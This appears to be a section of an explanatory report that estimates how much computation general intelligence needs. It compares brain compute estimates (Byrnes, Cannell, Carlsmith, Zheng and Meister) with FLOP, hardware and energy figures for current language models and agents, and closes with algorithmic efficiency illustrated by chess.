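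Byrnes answers that an AI wouldn't need to store 10¹⁴ separate connections if a person's knowledge fits in a much smaller space. Cannell replies that compact storage requires more computation. GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly but uses nearly all of its parameters for every word, whereas a larger, sparser system can use only the few it needs. If Cannell is right, Byrnes can't assume that an AI could work with both little memory and little computation.

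Byrnes tested this by comparing GPT-3 with the parts of the brain that handle language. He estimated that a forward and a backward pass through the model take about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A tenth of a brain that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allowed for a thought. If the two do similar work, GPT-3 needs a tenth as much computation, even though its storage is compact. Cannell estimated about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the model and anywhere from 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹² for the brain, so either could use less. He added that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text, and he thinks its vast number of synapses makes that possible.

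In his 2024 update, Byrnes partly accepted this last point. He now thinks spare memory helps a brain learn by letting it track a huge number of unlikely ideas in case evidence for one of them builds up. But he guesses that this tracking accounts for less than 1% of the brain's signals, and that an AI could do the rest of its thinking with a small, compressed memory. Cannell's figure of 100 cards follows if that guess is badly wrong and an AI has to consult a memory as large as the brain's full set of synapses whenever it thinks.

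## Which of the brain's work an AI could do without

Estimates of the brain's computation cover everything the brain does, including work that a machine built to write software or design experiments could skip. Many people expect the operations essential to those tasks to need far less compute than a whole brain.

Their argument starts from the human brain, which has general intelligence, so the compute it uses must be enough for general intelligence. Some of that compute serves functions a general AI doesn't need, such as smell, control of a body and making up for slow nerve signals. Evolution shaped the rest for survival rather than for science or programming, so the brain probably does those jobs inefficiently, and an AI could do them with much less compute. Every step is plausible, but someone who accepts them all still doesn't know whether "much less" means half as much or a millionth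 as much.

### Where the argument is open to objection

Hardly anyone disputes that the brain's compute is enough for intelligence in principle, but the software is an obstacle. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes lists ways his own low estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. Any AI they knew how to build would then need more compute than the brain.

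Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that about half of the human cortex serves the senses and movement, with vision alone taking 27%. An AI that worked only with text might do without all of these functions, but one that had to read graphs or run a laboratory would need vision, the largest of them. Byrnes guesses that dropping functions like smell saves "a factor of 2 or something". Judging by the cortex figures, even a machine with no senses or body would not save much more than that.

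Treating a brain region as surplus based on its usual job is also risky, because in people born blind, the visual cortex processes sentences. Language is easier to separate from thought. People with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language through brain damage, can still solve arithmetic and algebra problems and reason about what others are thinking. So the language areas are not essential for those kinds of reasoning, at least in adults who had language when they learned to reason. An AI would still need language to take instructions and report results.

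The biggest possible saving depends on how well evolution optimized the rest of the brain. Byrnes describes two schools of thought, one of which expects AI eventually to beat the brain's efficiency by a huge margin, because evolution has no foresight and hardly selected for skill at writing code or inventing technology. The other expects AI to remain much less efficient than the brain for a long time. On this view, programmers will struggle to reproduce the brain's machinery because evolution has tuned it finely, as if training a learning algorithm on millions of lifetimes instead of one.

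Byrnes mostly rejects the second view. He accepts that some fine-tuning matters, for example in how the brain's networks are laid out, but thinks a small team could get it right by trial and error. He isn't very sympathetic to the first view either, because when people propose a better design for a mind, he usually thinks that the brain already works that way or that the brain's way is better. He still expects some saving beyond the factor of two, because people have done science too briefly for evolution to have adapted the brain to it. He calls this saving larger but uncertain and gives no figure for it.

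Neurons and silicon chips perform different basic operations, and one may suit the method behind human intelligence far better than the other. Byrnes expects this difference to affect the computing requirement more than leaving out smell would, but the brain could have the advantage as easily as the chip.

### Chess, and whether science is like it

Chess is the best-measured case of people using their brains for something evolution never prepared them for. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec rated its special chess chips as equal to a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, compared with his 100 million for the brain. If the two players were about equally good, Kasparov's efficiency at chess was

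3 million ÷ 100 million ≈ 1/30

Moravec found an efficiency of 1/30 plausible for Kasparov "but hardly anyone else", and took it as support for his estimate of the whole brain's power. The support is weak, because if the brain were ten times as powerful as he estimated, Kasparov's efficiency would have been 1/300, and nobody had grounds to rule that out. The figure also depends on Deep Blue's software. A program that played as well with a tenth of the computation would also lower Kasparov's efficiency to 1/300, and later chess programs have needed far less computation than Deep Blue did. So 1/30 is an upper limit if Moravec was right about the brain.

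The brain is much less efficient at arithmetic. Moravec put people's ability to do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second (a millionth of a MIPS), which on his figures is an efficiency below 10⁻¹⁴. Science presumably falls somewhere in the enormous range between arithmetic and the things brains evolved to do.

In 2018 remarks that Byrnes quotes, Christiano suggested that science might be closer to chess than people assume in how little brainpower it needs. He said that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a human. He thought human brains are clearly better suited to science than to chess, but that nobody knows how much better. He found it "totally conceivable" that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would badly outcompete people at both.

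Byrnes did a rough check of the insect comparison. A network like that of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, has fewer than 50 million learned numbers, while a honey bee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. The chess network is therefore at least 20 times smaller, but it may not use less computation. Such a network applies most of its numbers at each of the board's 64 squares, so evaluating one position can take around 3 billion multiplications. If each of the bee's synapses passes on one signal per second, modelling them takes 1 to 100 billion FLOP/s, based on Carlsmith's estimate of the computation needed per signal. A chess program using such a network would need more than that to examine a hundred positions a second. Christiano's claim holds for computation only if a program that uses less of it plays as well.

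In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell argues that chess tells us little about science. A tiny program can predict exactly what any move will do to a chess or Go board. A network for such a game soon stops improving as it grows, so most of a human brain is wasted on it. The real world is vastly more complicated, and larger networks keep getting better at predicting it. Cannell concludes that the brain's size suits it to the real world and is a handicap only in small games.

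A commenter on his essay replied that the brain's disadvantage should then shrink as games get more complex, yet AI also became superhuman at Dota 2, a video game far more complex than chess. This counts against the simplest form of Cannell's explanation, though Dota 2 has fixed rules and a program can practise it as often as its developers want. Little of science is like that, although some parts come close, such as searching for a proof when a computer can check each step. But noticing that a strange result matters, for example, draws on broad knowledge of the world.

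Cannell grants that specialised networks such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can greatly exceed human performance in a narrow field. Moravec thought that a general-purpose machine might use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for a task. So Christiano's crow-sized scientist could exist without being a general intelligence. To support the argument about essential operations, it would have to learn new subjects as well as people do, and success at chess is not evidence that it could.

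### Missing parts and smaller brains

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is the most obvious candidate for a part an AI could do without. Byrnes considers it a "massive workaround" for slow nerve signals. Even at 100 metres per second, which is fast for a nerve, a signal takes ten milliseconds to travel a metre. By the time the brain receives a signal about where a moving hand is, the hand has already moved, and the cerebellum seems to help by predicting what a movement will do. An electrical signal in a wire travels a metre in a few billionths of a second.

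Byrnes says the cerebellum has half of the brain's neurons. Cell counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues put the share at 80%, or about 69 billion out of 86 billion. But most of these cells are tiny, and the cerebellum has a smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons. The usual estimates of the brain's computation multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, so leaving out the cerebellum would lower them by much less than 80%.

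A very small number of people are born without a cerebellum. Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness and turned out to have none. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was six or walked until she was seven, and her speech was still slurred and her walk unsteady. But she understood what people said to her, had married and had a daughter. Her case shows that someone can talk and run a household without the structure that normally holds most of the brain's neurons. It doesn't show that the cerebellum adds nothing to thought, because the rest of her brain had adapted since before birth and her development was slow. Zheng and Meister also note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that some compartments of the cerebellum serve cognition and exchange signals with the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning.

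People can sometimes survive losing half of the cortex too. Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one hemisphere of the brain. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had this operation in childhood. Their language was intact, and their main brain networks were organised much like other people's, though with stronger connections between networks. One hemisphere can therefore support general intelligence in the ordinary sense. However, many other patients have intellectual disabilities, and it is hard to tell how much is due to the operation rather than the disease. Patients also usually lose fine control of one hand and sight on one side. Even the best outcomes suggest that an AI could reduce the computing power it needs by only about a factor of two.

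Birds show that flexible problem-solving requires far fewer neurons than the 86 billion in a human brain. Some crows make tools, and ravens, which belong to the crow family, can solve unfamiliar puzzles. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species in 2016. A raven has about 2.2 billion, a fortieth of the human total, and also uses them to fly and find food. About 1.2 billion of these are in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the human cortex, which has about 16 billion. A blue-and-yellow macaw, a large parrot, has about 3.1 billion neurons, with 1.9 billion in the pallium.

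But crows don't do science, and we can't tell from neuron counts whether a crow-sized brain could do it if it were organised differently. Wack (2026) argues that rodents, primates, humans and whales differ in intelligence because their brains have different architectures, so adding neurons would not turn one kind into another. If so, neuron counts are a poor guide to intelligence, because a small brain with the right architecture might outperform a large one with the wrong architecture.

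Cannell's account of human evolution supports Christiano's view, though he didn't intend it to. Cannell thinks human brains are ordinary primate brains, scaled up and trained for longer, and that without culture people would be little smarter than apes. If he is right, much of what makes people good at science is in their books and teachers. A small AI that could learn from human writing would have access to it too, though nobody has shown how small such an AI could be.

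### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister looked at the brain from the other end, by measuring how much information human behaviour contains. One bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. A fast typist writes two words a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

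Other activities have similar rates. A champion studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits per second. The lowest rates are around 5. Estimates go up to 39 for speech and 45 for reading, though the speech figure is too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language.

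The senses take in far more. Each of the eye's 6 million cone cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. People therefore act on roughly one bit in every hundred million they receive. Zheng and Meister distinguish a fast "outer brain", which handles the large volume of signals from the senses and to the muscles, from a slow "inner brain", which combines the few bits that matter with goals and memories to make decisions. They can explain why the outer brain needs billions of neurons, but not why the inner brain does.

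Known circuits for the inner brain's kind of work are tiny. One simulation reproduced many features of how monkeys make simple decisions with just 2,000 model neurons. Each such neuron takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, so together they need at most 26 million FLOP/s, not counting the synapses. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 units, the equivalent of a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly flies, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has 5,000 times as many.

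The number of bits in a choice has little to do with the computation needed to make it well, so a low bit rate doesn't show that thinking needs almost no computation. A grandmaster who spends three minutes choosing one of 32 legal moves produces five bits, or about 0.03 bits per second. Deep Blue would have carried out the equivalent of 5 × 10¹⁴ instructions in the same three minutes to make the same five-bit choice.

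What the figure covers is also disputed. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) stresses that it counts only differences that affect the task, such as which key is pressed but not how hard. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but said that unconscious processes such as walking might run at much higher rates. According to Xie and Alanwar, he and his colleague Pruszynski have argued that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the nervous system's neurons. That would fit the idea that much of the brain's work is of little use to a machine without a body.

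Zheng and Meister's own tentative explanation, however, is that the inner brain's neurons reroute signals several times a second as a person moves between tasks. Daily life consists of thousands of brief "microtasks". Making tea takes 45, and each needs its own selection of sensory signals and its own movements. An AI that had to switch between very different problems might need something similar. Most research on the inner brain uses tasks about as simple as having a mouse choose repeatedly between the same two pictures, which would never reveal this rerouting.

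Zheng and Meister also reject a popular argument that the brain is wasteful because its neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work. Carlsmith leaned towards low estimates partly for this reason. Zheng and Meister answer that a single neuron conveys about two bits per spike, and that one fibre of the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond. A small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person in part of the visual field, which would be odd if nearby cells duplicated the work of the lost ones.

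Zheng and Meister do see an enormous surplus in storage. At about five bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold some 50 terabytes. Someone who absorbed ten bits every second for 100 years without sleeping would collect less than 4 gigabytes, and the whole genome would add at most 0.8 gigabytes. This roughly agrees with Byrnes's original guess of 10 gigabytes, which he reached in a different way. The estimate assumes that people learn nothing substantial through perception they are unaware of. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing proposal for how people could, but they haven't measured whether people do.

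### Cannell's case that the brain is already efficient

Cannell disputes the idea that brains are wasteful, mainly as Yudkowsky presents it. Yudkowsky claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, because neurons must pump thousands of ions across their membranes to recover from each spike. He also expected the brain's software to be less than 1% efficient. He added that general intelligence should be achievable with fewer total operations on hardware that can perform a billion operations in sequence each second, compared with about a hundred for neurons.

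In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell assumes the brain handles 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per signal. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules per signal, only about 30 times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Each signal involves reading a stored value, multiplying, adding and writing a value back, and Cannell thinks no ordinary computer could do all that reliably on so little energy. For speed, successful AI systems work in parallel, as brains do, because a program that runs one instruction at a time leaves nearly all of a modern chip's almost 100 billion transistors idle.

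The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that multiplying two eight-bit numbers means erasing at most 16 bits, which takes about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, half of what Cannell's calculation leaves for each signal. Cannell answered that this figure ignores the extra energy needed for reliable switching and for the wires. He added that his limits apply to conventional computers and that exotic machines, such as quantum computers or ones that avoid erasing information, could eventually do better. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* found the criticism unconvincing for that reason.

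Published estimates disagree just as sharply. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the Landauer limit for the brain's work at 2.37 watts and its actual use for computing and communication at 3 watts, which would make it 79% efficient. But 2.37 watts is enough to erase 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second, or about 8 million for each of Cannell's 10¹⁴ signals. The brain looks efficient only because the calculation assumes that every signal involves a huge amount of information processing. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements on blowflies, whose visual systems use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, some 17 million times Landauer's minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist, like Byrnes, regards signalling along axons as very far from the limit.

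This dispute has limited bearing on which operations are essential, because it concerns the energy each operation uses. A brain could perform every operation with as little energy as physics permits and still use a thousand times more operations than a task requires, as a perfectly efficient calculator would if someone multiplied by adding the same number over and over.

Cannell's argument about software is more relevant. Evolution has been varying neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and has produced similar solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers later found much the same solutions. He concludes that a radically better general method, if there is one, must be very hard to find. This is reasonable evidence about methods that evolution could reach by modifying existing brains made of slow neurons. It is weaker evidence about methods that need long chains of fast,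 exact steps, which no brain could have used.

Differences between people also pose a problem for Cannell's argument. A commenter pointed out that Einstein contributed far more to science than an average person without having more computing power. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates such gaps, because science rewards whoever makes a discovery first, and that human ability seems to level off at the top. Yet he accepts that some programmers are about ten times as productive as others, through a mix of talent, an early start and long concentration. If brains of roughly the same size can differ that much, most of them are getting far less programming out of their compute than they could. Cannell says he has found room for "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude of improvement "here or there", but he thinks engineers will have to use up much of it just to build a powerful general AI.

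## What today's AI systems use when they run

Engineers can directly count the arithmetic operations an AI system performs. When a system does a job that people do, that much computation is sufficient for the job, however much the brain turns out to use.

### Two operations per parameter

For each token it reads or writes, a language model performs one multiplication and one addition with every parameter (learned number) it uses, hence the rule in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI:

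FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that particular token, which in many recent models are a small share of the total. A model with 10¹¹ active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second performs

2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

or a hundredth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers probably enough to match a brain.

Long inputs add to this, because the model also relates each token to the ones before it, a process called attention. Many separate units, called heads, do this in each of the model's layers. Every head keeps two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which it uses to judge how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The extra arithmetic is

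FLOP per token = 2 × (key length + value length) × earlier tokens × heads × layers

In a model with 60 layers, 64 attention heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each, attention uses about 2 million FLOP per new token for every earlier token. That is 16 billion FLOP after 8,000 tokens and 250 billion after 128,000. If the model has 32 billion active parameters, they account for 64 billion FLOP per token. Compared with the parameters alone, attention raises the total by a quarter at 8,000 tokens and to about five times as much at 128,000.

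The model in that example is the same size as Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on Epoch AI's index. It has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Not counting attention, it performs 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second, which is about 0.3% of Carlsmith's figure. GLM-5, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active, and performs 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s at the same speed. Kimi K2.6 stores its keys and values in compressed form, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention when generating text. After 128,000 tokens of text, a model of this kind could need 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

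The companies behind the leading closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, don't publish the models' sizes. If one of these models had a trillion active parameters, generating 50 tokens a second would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, still a tenth of 10¹⁵.

### From seconds to finished jobs

These per-second figures can mislead, because the operator chooses how fast a model runs. *InferenceX Articles*, from the AI hardware testing firm SemiAnalysis, reports that special software ran GLM-5 at up to 500 tokens a second for one user. By the two-FLOP rule, that takes 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten times the rate at 50 tokens a second, but the model does the same total arithmetic to write the same answer. The number of tokens also varies, because many models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer a hard question. A fairer comparison is the total compute that a person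 and a machine each use to finish the same job.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in an eight-hour working day. With the same amount of compute, a model with 10¹¹ active parameters could read and write 144 million tokens, and Kimi K2.6 could process 450 million. An AI agent (a model that works through a job step by step, using tools) that finishes a day's work in fewer tokens has used less compute than the person's brain would.

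The number of tokens a job takes varies enormously. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of demanding tests. That buys at most 3.3 million tokens at the model's full price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million each per day. Epoch AI also says that Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If each output token came with 25 input tokens, the ratio Epoch AI assumes for Meta, the total would be 650 million tokens.

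| Use | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Brain time at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, one test task | 3.3 million | 2 × 10¹¹ (assumed) | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 11 minutes |
| Average Meta employee, one day | 24 million | 2 × 10¹¹ (assumed) | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 80 minutes |
| Apple engineer at the limit, one day | 650 million | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 12 hours |

Most of the tokens in the last two rows are input. An agent often rereads the same text at every step, and its operator can store the results of earlier processing, so the true totals may be lower. Attention over long texts raises them. The table doesn't show how much human work the tokens replaced. A heavy user might get several days' work from 650 million tokens, or a lot of code that is later discarded.

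On these figures, agents generally use less compute in a day than the brain of the person they work for, and the heaviest users' agents use about as much. But this result depends on Carlsmith's central estimate. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of his main range, the break-even point for the larger model falls to 1.4 million tokens a day. Even the average Meta employee's agents use far more than that. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the break-even point rises to 14 billion tokens a day.

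The comparison also requires that the agent finish the job, and agents have finished some very large ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, mentions a 500,000-line program that AI translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Finishing such a job shows that the total FLOP the agent used was enough for it.

AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) gave them tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. The following month, Hong (2026) tested both companies' newer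 models and four others for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee.

Paid freelance work is harder still. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out.

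If failures were random, an agent with a 15.8% success rate would need about six attempts on average, and so about six times the compute of a single attempt, to complete a project acceptably. But many failures probably come from skills the agent lacks, such as judging whether a drawing looks right, and more attempts won't help. For those projects, the agent's token count doesn't show how much compute an acceptable result would take.

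### GPT-3 and the language areas of the brain

Byrnes made an early comparison between a working language model and the brain in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimating that GPT-3 uses about a tenth as much compute per thought as the brain's language areas.

His figure for GPT-3 is too low by the two-FLOP rule. He allowed 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a forward pass, which produces a token, plus a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters during training. But with 175 billion parameters, the forward pass alone takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and the backward pass takes about twice that, for a total of about 10¹². His figure is still about right for running GPT-3, since a finished model needs only the forward pass to write. It leaves out learning, which a brain does while it works and GPT-3 doesn't.

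Byrnes's assumption that one token corresponds to one thought lasting 0.3 seconds matters more. It makes sense for someone talking, because people speak at roughly three tokens a second. But if a thought takes nine tokens, GPT-3's advantage over the brain disappears. With Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain instead of Byrnes's 10¹⁴, the advantage would disappear at 86 tokens per thought.

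The comparison also assumes that GPT-3 and the language areas do similar work. In the discussion below the essay, Cannell cited studies that found similar patterns of activity in language models and people's language areas, and concluded that the two mostly perform the same computations. A commenter thought the studies showed only that parts of each respond to the same words. In reply, Byrnes imagined that the visual cortex worked like a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, but that scientists knew only about fully connected networks, which connect every unit to every other. The scientists would find that the cortex and these networks learn similar features in similar layers, and might wrongly conclude that the cortex was fully connected. Similar activity is therefore weak evidence that two systems work the same way, and even weaker evidence that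 they need the same amount of compute.

GPT-3 also used far more compute per token than its abilities required. Kimi K2.6, a later model, is much more capable and uses less than a fifth as much compute per token, though it may write many more tokens. If Byrnes had been able to use it instead of GPT-3 in 2023, his method would have made the brain look five times less efficient, without any new evidence about the brain.

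### The same performance for less

Small models now catch up with large ones quickly. According to an Epoch AI page that Longterm Wiki archived in March 2026, a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The small models had at most 40 billion parameters, so they needed no more than 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, not counting attention. Epoch AI compared them with the leading models using two exams, an index that combines several tests, and a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

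An earlier estimate was that open-weight models of any size lag behind the best models by 5 to 22 months. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart estimated that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. However, the best open-weight models are often far too big to run on a gaming graphics card.

A small model that matches a larger one's benchmark scores may still be less capable. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Hong and colleagues raise a similar problem with AI benchmarks in general, comparing it to teaching a pupil to pass a particular exam. Small models can also store fewer facts, which matters little for a self-contained maths problem but more in a job that depends on obscure knowledge. The evidence from gaming cards shows that the compute needed for the tested skills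 has fallen steeply. Showing the same for whole jobs would require testing the small models on something like the Remote Labor Index.

Prices show a similar trend for models of all sizes. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a faster estimate by Emberson and Roodman (2026), who found an average factor of 13 a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. The rate varies widely with the benchmark and score chosen. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found factors from 9 to 900 a year, including 40 for matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions.

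Prices can fall without any saving in compute, because chips get cheaper and companies compete. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about a factor of 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result for difficult science questions as 3.22 (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75) and the hardware part as about 1.3, for a combined factor of about 4.

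Even the factor of 3 may overstate the saving in FLOP, because it could include gains from keeping chips busier, which doesn't reduce the arithmetic. If the factor is right, an answer of fixed quality needs about 1/27 as much compute after three years. The compute needed to train a model to a given level has also been falling.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models, by contrast, rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are bigger and reason at greater length. The amount of compute that was barely enough for a task one year may be more than enough the next, even as the hardest tasks AI can do keep getting more expensive.

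### Why the hardware has to be bigger than the FLOP count suggests

Running Kimi K2.6 for one user at 50 tokens a second takes 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. An Nvidia GB200 chip, which Epoch AI uses in its calculations, can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, over 3,000 times as much. But the model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, even at half a byte each, and the chip's memory holds only about 186. Serving that one user therefore takes at least three chips, which together can perform almost 10,000 times the arithmetic required.

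The other obstacle is memory bandwidth, which limits large models as well as small ones. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, all of them used for every token, running on 20 H100 chips. The chips take about 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token and 27 milliseconds to read the parameters from memory.

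Operators get round this by batching, or serving many users at once. Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, when each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. To write those 1,000 tokens, the rack spends 868 milliseconds reading parameters, whether it serves one person or several hundred. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading the stored keys and values, and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, which the rack can do at the same time as the reading. The time for a batch of B users is therefore

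the larger of (868 + 0.5 × B) and (1.5 × B) milliseconds

Reading and arithmetic take equal time at about 870 users. A single user would occupy the whole rack for 0.87 seconds, while 870 users together would occupy it for 1.3 seconds, or 1.5 milliseconds each. Beyond 870 users, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down. Attention makes the arithmetic grow faster than the reading as inputs get longer, so with 25,000 input tokens the two take equal time at about 130 users.

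Real racks fall short of this. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of a slightly older Kimi model, they fit best when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. It estimates that a rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second. If the rack also processes eight input tokens for each output token, the two-FLOP rule gives 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about a third of the rack's peak.

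Some methods do more arithmetic but need less hardware for the same output. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. The work on wrong predictions is wasted, but the hardware reads the large model's parameters less often, and a rack's total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Smaller batches give each user faster answers but make each token more expensive, a tradeoff that *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models mathematically. An AI that has to work as quickly as possible for one person therefore needs much more hardware than one user's share of a rack that serves many people at once.

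FLOP/s can also understate progress in hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

### Energy

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the best AI chips at about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule on paper, but uses 10¹² as a realistic figure to account for cooling, moving data and idle time. At that rate, a machine would need 1,000 watts to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 50 times the brain's power. Sharma assumes the brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, in which case the machine would need 500 times the brain's power. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range, the machine would need only 10 watts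 and would be more efficient than the brain.

Comparing the energy used per job avoids having to choose a figure for the brain's FLOP/s. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on the model's size. Epoch AI estimates that the average Meta employee's agents write about a million tokens a day, which would take 100 to 2,000 watt-hours at those rates. A brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour day. Even 2,000 watt-hours would cost only 20 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Byrnes similarly argued that electricity for a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour, well below his local minimum wage.

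## How far better algorithms replace hardware

A better program on a slow computer can often match a mediocre program on a fast one. On a chart of compute against program quality, the points that give the same result, such as the same strength at chess, form a curve of equal performance. Moving along this curve means trading hardware for software.

In the simplest case, a better method acts like extra hardware:

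effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Some algorithmic improvements help far more at large scales, so the amount of hardware they replace depends on how much is already in use. Many forecasts of AI progress instead assume that the gain is the same at every scale, so a method ten times as efficient always needs a tenth of the compute to reach a given level of performance.

### Chess on a 1994 desktop computer

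Chess is the cleanest test, because the Elo rating measures playing strength on a single scale and programs from different decades can play each other. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it ran on a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. In 2020 a researcher looked for the oldest ordinary computer that could have played as well with modern software.

The researcher used Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with hand-written rules. A slower processor examines fewer positions in the same time, so the researcher imitated old machines by limiting how many positions the program could examine in a game. Stockfish played 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs, which tied the results to known ratings. The researcher then used benchmarks on old processors to convert each limit into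 instructions per second and estimate roughly which year's computers could reach that speed.

On a 2019 machine, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2850, the same as Kasparov's. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994, reaches 70 MIPS. With Stockfish 8, an ordinary PC could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. This is an example of a hardware overhang, in which far more computing hardware exists than newly found software needs.

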